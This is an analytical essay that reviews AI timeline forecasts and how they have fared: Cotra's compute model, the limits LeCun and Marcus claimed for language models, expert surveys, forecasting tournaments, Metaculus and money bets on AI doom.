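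If transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth (12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6)) and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Cotra's full model gave later dates than this simplified calculation, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also let AI speed up AI research, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

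Her figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that figure because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research found the opposite, with efficiency improving much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the savings. In the simplified example, using the study's own figure would have shortened the predicted wait by about three and a half years, so her adjustment accounts for only a third of the error.

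She had warned readers that algorithms were the part of the model she had researched least. But the published model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters favoured by 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out the likely reason. She had entered fixed values for inputs like algorithmic progress when she should have entered ranges, so the uncertainty she warned about didn't widen the forecast.

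One commenter on Alexander's essay suspected that social pressure had largely decided Cotra's answer in advance, and that if her algorithm estimate had been higher, some other input would have been lower. Alexander replied that she had used the only directly relevant study. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision had changed several other inputs and hardly touched that one, so she'd had room to reach an earlier date. Another forecaster recalled that at the time he had set each input in her spreadsheet to match his own beliefs and got a median of about 2030. Although none of this shows that Cotra adjusted the model to get the answer she wanted, it does show that a model with this many uncertain inputs constrains the answer less than its detail suggests, which was also titotal's complaint about the early model behind *AI 2027*.

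Yudkowsky, who had attacked the report for relying on biology at all, was right that 2050 was too late. But he also expected researchers to find a new paradigm that would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and Alexander thinks this had not happened by February 2026.

Cotra has kept revising her forecasts. In a later comment she gave a weaker milestone even odds of arriving by 2031 or 2032, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she wrote that forecasts she had made only weeks earlier were much too conservative.

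### What language models were supposed to be unable to do

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are the best-known critics of the idea that language models will lead to AGI. They argued mainly about the limits of language models rather than about dates, and some of those limits can be checked.

LeCun shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes it down. He said even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

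In 2023 LeCun offered a more mathematical argument. A language model writes one token, roughly a word, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never is. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to mistakes the model can't recover from, and models that reason step by step can notice a mistake and go back. METR has found AI systems that succeed half the time at tasks that take people 16 hours. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens, LeCun's formula would require an error rate of about one in 140,000. It seems much more likely that the systems make plenty of mistakes and fix them.

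LeCun still thinks that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds AI with a model of the physical world. His broader claim, that text teaches a machine too little about physical things, has held up better than his example. It fits the two milestones that were still unmet when Barnett's bet ended.

Marcus has made claims that are easier to score. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not be able to do three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were to follow a film and explain what is going on, answer questions reliably about a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

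Marcus's prediction looks safe for now on the kitchen task. It looks much less safe on the proof task, since OpenAI has used GPT-6 Astra to formalise a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. However, the task requires AI to formalise "arbitrary" proofs, not just one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that by February 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months, but the results were imperfect. The outcome of the coding task is therefore likely to depend on Marcus's requirement that the code be free of bugs, which few human programmers would meet. That requirement was in his original list, so he can hold AI to it without changing his criteria.

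Marcus's most famous claim was the title of a March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The essay didn't say how to measure whether that had happened. GPT-4 came out a year later, and critics quoted the title back at him. He has replied that he was talking about reliability, and that models still make things up. They do, but a claim that fits both rapid and slow progress isn't much use as a forecast. His list of five tasks is far better, but it covers only the years to 2029, so winning the bet wouldn't show that AGI is decades away.

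### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei and Christiano, spent about a year and a half arguing that AI lacked basic abilities to learn on the job. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI was at most a couple of years, and possibly only months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He now expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could do so as early as 2027.

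Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won Olympiad gold, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord, whose essay on the subject Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees but thinks this supports his own view, since AI solved the problem without those abilities. He then argues that AI research depends on them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is of little use to them by itself. AI companies mostly want to know which training recipe produces a better model, and they can find out by trying many.

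The step from mathematics to AI research is the weakest. A computer can check a proof cheaply, but testing a new training method at full scale may be very expensive, so a company can test far fewer methods than proofs. But Patel also had direct evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Patel hasn't repudiated his old argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. But he now expects automated research to supply whatever is missing. This revision is coherent, and he made it before any deadline passed. It may also be smaller than it sounds, because "the better part of a decade" from early 2026 could mean 2032 or so, and he gave no probability for either date.

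Two weeks later he hosted a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that they disagree mainly about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

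Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips and data. Efficiency gains alone would have to sustain the improvement through many factors of ten, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. He thinks there is too little evidence to consider this likely.

Erdil is one of the slower forecasters in the current debate, but his forecasts have also moved a long way. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median for the year when US economic growth passes 5% used to be 2055–2060. Full automation is a different event, but it should push growth well above 5%, so it seems unlikely to happen before growth passes that level. If that is right, Erdil now expects full automation at least 15 years earlier than he used to.

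Erdil's 20% forecast and Kokotajlo's 50% forecast are close enough that the outcome in 2029 won't settle much between them. The odds on Kokotajlo's view relative to Erdil's should fall by about three-eighths if no explosion has happened by then, and multiply by 2.5 if one has. Erdil has also made predictions that can be checked sooner. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

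### No AGI on New Year's Day 2030

Some sceptics have made firm predictions that are still open. In April 2025 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum said that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI, and that AGI would "still not be imminent". The second claim makes the forecast easier to refute, because the arrival of AGI in early 2030 would also prove it wrong, but both "imminent" and "AGI" need definitions.

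The essay gave more than a dozen reasons. Chatbots made absurd errors, most experts and superforecasters expected AGI to take 50 to 100 years, investors weren't pricing in imminent AGI, earlier predictions of it had been wrong, and companies had gained little productivity. Progress on self-driving cars had been "dismal". Much of the talk about AGI also sounded to the author like a millennial cult.

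The first reason on the list was ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Ordinary people find the puzzles easy, but OpenAI's models up to GPT-4.5 had scored roughly zero, and the best "reasoning" models were still below 5%. The author said a chart of the GPT models' scores would be mostly a flat line. A commenter replied that models often go from failing a test completely to scoring very high, and that this might happen within a generation or two.

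It did. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize.

The author wrote that no score on ARC-AGI-2, not even 100%, would show that a system is AGI, and hoped that AI would solve the puzzles within a few years. But the author also said that a high score would show progress towards AGI, and that a failure to score highly over the next several years would show slow or no progress. The high score came within 20 months. By the essay's own standard, its first argument now supports the opposite conclusion, and the author should be less confident about 2030.

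Other reasons to think dangerous AI is decades away have also weakened. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist sceptical of short timelines, says that Waymo "basically now has working self-driving technology". The median forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters are now less than 25 years away. However, the record of failed predictions has grown since 2025, and the argument from that record still deserves some weight. The prediction that dangerous AI is decades away could easily come true. It would then be right even though its best evidence had failed, much as Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late.

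### Slow robots and safe AI

None of these revisions shows that AI will be dangerous. Barnett's timelines shortened by decades, and he remains optimistic about the outcome. In one forum comment, he puts the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at around 1%. This estimate excludes a doom scenario in which AI systems replace humanity and flourish, because those systems would count as intelligent life from Earth.

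With shorter timelines, the case for feeling safe depends more on whether an intelligence explosion would turn out well. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. Someone who accepts that figure and wants to be at least 95% sure of avoiding doom from such an explosion must believe that the chance of it turning out badly is no more than 25%. When forecasts pointed to 2055–2060, people could feel safe until 2029 without having a view on that. Erdil and Kokotajlo spent part of their conversation on a related question, whether it means anything that today's AI systems mostly seem nice.

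LeCun's doubts about the speed of AI progress are more closely tied to his optimism about its effects. He has argued that future AI will be controllable because engineers will build it around explicit objectives and guardrails, and that language models are not controllable in this way. If language models or their close descendants reach dangerous abilities first, his reassurance won't apply to them. Marcus is also sceptical about the speed of progress, but he never offered much reassurance about its effects and has long called for strict regulation of AI.

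The strongest remaining argument that AI doom is far off is that AI depends on people to run the mines, power stations and chip factories that keep it going. An AI that killed everyone before it could run these itself would soon break down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could manage without people. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not be able to within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20.

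Lee argues from his experience with delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere when he reported on them six years earlier, but still haven't. He adds that a robot's hands have to match human touch, that its body has to run for years without going back to the factory, and that much of what chip workers know isn't written down. Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, and that AI companies' demand for chips will pay for automating chip-making. She also thinks superintelligent AI could do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory work and developing tiny self-copying machines, the danger that Yudkowsky had expected by 2010.

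Even if Lee is right, his 50-year figure applies only to extinction. He agrees that AI could in principle run a whole society a decade or more before robots can do everything, by giving orders through earpieces to people who wear cameras. He thinks the AI would need tens of millions of these people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

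## Surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo, Amodei and Barnett all volunteered their dates, and people with striking dates are more likely to do so. Surveys and forecasting panels reduce this bias by also reaching people who would otherwise have said nothing. But a small change in the question, or a change in who responds, can move the answer by decades.

### Always 20 years away

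An old complaint about human-level AI is that it is always about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI* using 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the date by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance of human-level AI, if there was one, and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Thirty-four of the dates, or 36%, fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their dates had been set about as far ahead as those of the rest.

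The complaint that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away is partly true but exaggerated. Almost two-thirds of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied fell outside that range, and experts' predictions often differed by 50 years. They also found no support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

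Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, rested on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, explains the error in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Armstrong and Sotala thought one column marked who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data by profession, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but they suggest that the people most committed to building AGI expected it soonest.

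AI Impacts then removed duplicates and survey results that someone had entered as single predictions, which left 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people looked about as far ahead before 2000 as after it. This is weak support for the old complaint that AI always stays the same number of years away, because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, which gave the dates little time to slip.

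The collection also shows that predictions people volunteer tend to give earlier dates than survey answers. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, and all six failed. But a survey from the 1970s covered about ten times as many people, and most of the computer scientists in it thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The field's reputation for failed early predictions therefore comes partly from who chose to speak. In the later data, survey dates were roughly ten years after those in public statements by similar people. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such biases make the dates in public statements less than a decade too early.

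### Every task or every job

Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They asked most respondents when machines working alone would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone they called high-level machine intelligence. They asked the others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

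| Wave | Researchers who answered | Even chance of doing every task | Even chance of doing every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21% of those contacted) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the results as "coming soon".

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks hardly changed, and the one for jobs became 26 years later. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) described the timeline for tasks as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time that had passed since 2016.

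The move in 2023 was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that in a single year, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for tasks moved earlier by 13 years and the date for jobs by 48. But the dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their expectations of what it would do next.

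The gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs is the best reason to distrust the headline dates. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet in all three waves the forecast for jobs was more than 60 years later than the forecast for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

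The survey also varied how it asked for dates. It gave half the respondents a probability and asked for a year, and gave the other half a number of years and asked for a probability. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks and asking for a probability instead of a number of years have effects that add up. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. The median researcher said it would take 20 years to reach an even chance that machines could do every task. In another random group, the median researcher gave a 2% chance that machines could do every job within 20 years.

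Adamczewski combined the tasks and jobs questions and got a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining them is right. He also found that people had reported the tasks figure far more widely than the jobs figure. Someone who quotes only the tasks figure, 2047, is therefore giving the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question, probably without knowing about the other. Reporting both would at least let readers see that the answers differ.

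Forecasts seem to depend less than they should on how human-level AI is defined. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a separate survey from 2019, in which human-level AI had only to beat the median worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is much easier than beating everyone at everything, as AI Impacts' 2016 survey required, but the researchers surveyed in 2019 gave almost the same even-odds date, about 2060.

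The researchers also thought that their own work would be among the last to be automated. In 2016 those who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in 41 years and AI researchers in 124. In 2023 AI Impacts asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and the most common answer was jobs in computing and mathematics. The AI Futures Project expects nearly the reverse, with AI research automated early and most other work afterwards. Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's development tasks, so the researchers' order looks wrong. A forecast that puts AI research last also excludes the possibility that AI could speed up the automation of other work by doing AI research.

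### Good forecasts in 2016, bad ones in 2022

Predictions about narrower tasks can be checked to some extent. In 2023, Alexander reviewed the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found the predictions remarkably good. Researchers had set six dates too early and six too late. They had expected AI to write a decent high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, but it hadn't.

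AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were much too late. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than the median forecast and none later, and eight of the nine came before the researchers had given them even a 10% chance of happening. AI had already reached some of them before the survey. For example, the researchers predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but an AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019. Such questions may have been unfair, since people don't expect a survey to ask them to predict something that has already happened. But ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

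Alexander argues that people choose a distance that sounds right, such as "about six years off" for something hard but possible, whatever year it is. If the event happens in 2023, a researcher who gave that answer in 2016 was one year too early, while one who gave it in 2022 was five years too late. The extreme version is Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which says that forecasts always put powerful AI about 30 years away. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date of the median milestone slipped by three years, halfway between the zero years expected if forecasters kept the same date and the six expected if they kept the same distance.

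A predicted date can reasonably slip if the event has the same chance of happening each year until it occurs. But AI progressed rapidly over these six years and several of the milestones were nearly met, so researchers following them closely should have cut their estimates of the time remaining by more. A simpler explanation is that many respondents worked on narrow problems in vision or robotics and had probably never thought about poker or history essays before the survey.

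The researchers' forecast for mathematics has since turned out to be even further off. In late 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took about three.

### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear war for the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants worked in teams, and the Institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

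AI experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about anything else. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The median researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gives at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts found the same 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, so the result can't be due to worried people being more likely to answer the survey.

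The superforecasters also expected AI to arrive later than the experts did. Both groups forecast when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview and learn an old Atari game. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI dates with the Institute, reports medians of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

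The superforecasters' later dates for AGI explain little of their disagreement with AI experts about extinction. On another question, superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI existed, and AI experts gave 87%. If AI can cause extinction only after AGI arrives, the risk once it does is about 0.5% by the superforecasters' numbers and about 3.4% by the experts', still a sevenfold gap. The calculation is rough, since only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, but it suggests that the two groups mainly disagreed about whether AGI would be dangerous.

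By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the progress AI actually made.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
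| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The Olympiad result alone should raise the odds of the experts' view of AI progress, relative to the superforecasters', by a factor of 3.7. The four results aren't independent, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence for the experts' view.

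The tournament gives little reason to think that the experts' 3% for extinction is also the better estimate. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture by even more than the superforecasters had. Among individuals, the Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy over the previous three years and beliefs about long-run risk, whether from AI or anything else.

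That result is weaker than it sounds, because most of the 38 questions were not about AI. Still, neither pessimists nor optimists can cite the tournament as evidence that the good forecasters agree with them. A sharper test will be whether Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts gave 9%.

Superforecasters' long-range forecasts of AGI also depend on the question, and they mean little without the definition used. In a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, although they had earlier given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The later survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, so the two answers don't contradict each other.

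The size of the extinction estimates may also depend on the answer format. In another of the Institute's surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds as "1 in" some number.

### The 2026 panel and a misread percentage

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters every month. In April–May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true, so the experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. Interpolating between the two dates puts their unconditional median at around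 2057. Both unconditional figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. The panel settles the question by vote, so the date may also fall some time after AGI arrives.

The panel's near-term forecasts look slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system managed tasks of 1.5 hours. If this time horizon doubled every seven months, its old rate, it would reach eight hours by the autumn of 2027, or in early 2027 at the four-month rate that Kokotajlo used in his April update. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That result nearly matched what both groups expected for the end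 of the year.

Experts on the panel disagree widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), in 2025 a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. AI solved one in 2026. A median of 2050 can hide a spread like that, and the experts who predicted earlier dates have been right more often lately.

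The panel's first report also misinterpreted one of its own figures. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum looked up the question and found that it asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality, not to give the probability of that scenario.

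The share of a panel expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that the scenario will happen. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it had. Another could think there was a 23% chance that the whole panel would say so. Both would answer 23%. The question also asked for the closest of three scenarios, which might still differ a lot from what happened.

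The blogger titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* model in detail, agreed and published a full analysis. The Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem, because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree.

### Metaculus since 2020

Surveys collect forecasts every year or so, whereas Metaculus lets anyone make a forecast and change it at any time. Its two main AGI questions each describe a single system that has to pass several tests. The easier question requires an AI that can pass the SAT (a US college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. The harder one adds expert-level questions, programming problems and the assembly of a Lego set.

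Alexander traced the forecast for the easier question, which started at 2055 in 2020 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason he could find, and fell sharply again around April 2022. By the end of October 2022, the medians were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed many other people's minds but hardly moved the forecast for the easier question. Metaculus's AGI forecast moved later again during 2025.

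The first of the two jumps in spring 2022 came after PaLM, a Google language model that was essentially a bigger GPT-3, and the second came after Gato. One forecaster explained that PaLM's results had been predictable but still removed uncertainty. That can justify a revision, but only in proportion to the uncertainty removed.

The date also depends on whether anyone gives one system all the tests, which has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. One of the site's top 100 forecasters was more worried that nobody would do this than that AI would be unable to pass.

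Metaculus has a good general record. According to figures Alexander cites for 1,373 yes-or-no questions, it beat a simple rule based on past frequencies, though its margin was about 30% smaller on questions about AI. But most of those questions resolved within months, so the record is weak evidence of how well Metaculus can predict a date decades away.

### When the panel changes

Suppose five forecasters have medians of 2030, 2035, 2050, 2060 and 2070, so the group's median is 2050. The two with the latest dates lose interest and drop out, and two newcomers join with medians of 2029 and 2032. The group's median is now 2032, 18 years earlier, although nobody has changed their mind.

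Every source in this section is open to this problem to some degree. Only 45 of the roughly 740 researchers in the 2022 survey had also answered in 2016. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, though Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers. On Metaculus, Kokotajlo mentioned he had not touched his forecast for almost two years before returning to it in April and May 2022, when the group's date moved sharply earlier. He thought dramatic news makes people revisit their forecasts and think harder, so a forecast can change after an event that was not itself the reason for the change.

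Comparing forecasts from the Institute's two projects can be misleading. Between 2022 and 2026, its superforecasters' date for AGI moved from 2060 to 2047, while its experts' date moved from 2046 to 2050. The later expert date is not good evidence that four years of rapid progress made experts expect AGI later, because the 2022 figure came from about two dozen experts, the 2026 panel includes many economists and policy researchers, and the 2026 definition of AGI is much harder to meet.

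The choice of forecasters can affect a predicted date even more than the definition of the milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. The Institute's panel, whose members were probably much less absorbed in AI than the survey's participants, put a broadly similar milestone 20 years later.

Surveying the same people twice helps separate changes of mind from changes in who responds. The Institute asked 264 panellists in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes of mind were small, and three-quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

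In April 2026 one forecaster did something similar for AGI dates, plotting the forecasts of people who had published at least two with some measure of uncertainty. Most of them moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, with a few exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025 most of those who revised their dates moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and the superforecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026 everyone who revised their dates moved them earlier.

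Because the same people appear throughout, newcomers can't have caused these swings. The pattern also counts against the idea that AGI forecasters only ever push their dates back. But the comparison has weaknesses, which its author acknowledged. People defined AGI differently, sometimes from one forecast to the next, and the author had to guess at many of the ranges and round the forecasts to four dates. One of the "people" is the whole Metaculus community, whose membership changes. Most of the others read each other's work, so a dozen revisions in the same direction aren't a dozen independent judgements. The unanimity of early 2026 also covers only those who published a new date, so it would leave out anyone who looked at the same evidence and saw no reason to change their forecast.

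## Bets on survival and on AI progress

Survey respondents lose nothing if their forecasts are wrong, so economists like to ask people with alarming forecasts to bet on them. A pessimist who won a bet on the end of the world would be dead and unable to collect, so the optimist pays first. The pessimist can use the money in the meantime, and repays a larger sum on an agreed date if the world is still there.

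The economist Garett Jones used the term "uninsurance" on Econlib (2012) for a contract in which the pessimist collects the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine.

### Three survival bets

In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200 in 2017 money unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so an AI takeover that left people alive wouldn't count as the end of the world. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, but not if the world ends because someone built an AI and turned it loose.

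The second bet was a hundred times larger. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to favour animal charities, put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all* (Grilo, 2024) gives the terms. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024.

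Colbourn then took a second bet, which Caplan announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* in April 2026. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will repay $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

### How sure the pessimist has to be

All three bets double the optimist's money in real terms, but they demand very different beliefs. Suppose the pessimist receives $1 now and owes $2 after *T* years, and money earns a real return of *r* a year. In today's money the repayment costs 2/(1 + *r*)ᵀ, and the pessimist makes it only if the world survives. If *p* is the chance of doom, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 2/(1 + *r*)ᵀ. The pessimist gains when this is less than $1, which means when

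*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)ᵀ/2

Grilo assumed a real return of 5%, roughly what global shares have earned since 1900. The table uses the same figure.

| Bet | Years | Yearly interest if everyone survives | Chance of doom above which the pessimist gains | The same, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | 13 | 5.5% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | 3.67 | 21% | 40% | 13% |
| Caplan–Colbourn | 3.7 | 21% | 40% | 13% |

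Caplan saw the 2017 bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thinks pessimists should find the 2026 version even more attractive, because AI has progressed faster than most people expected. But someone who was only just willing to accept the 2017 bet would have to believe that the yearly danger had risen nearly thirtyfold to accept the new one.

Caplan also remarks that nobody but Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him until Colbourn did. This is weaker evidence that pessimists are insincere than it seems. Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover within a year, if it stayed the same every year, would mean about a 32% chance over the length of the 2026 bet. A person with those beliefs should turn the bet down, even if every takeover would kill everyone.

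Colbourn was more pessimistic than that. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would not have to repay Grilo because of doom. At those odds, the expected repayment was worth about €8,400 in 2024 money, less than the €10,000 that PauseAI received. If people survive 2027, the odds on his forecast relative to Grilo's should fall by half. Survival would not be evidence against a forecast that AGI will arrive in the 2030s and kill everyone then.

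Grilo needed a 60% chance of getting his money back with the agreed return, and he expected to receive about 90% of what was owed. By his own figures, the chance of extinction during the bet was less than one in two million, so nearly all his doubt was about whether Colbourn would pay.

### Objections and Colbourn's answers

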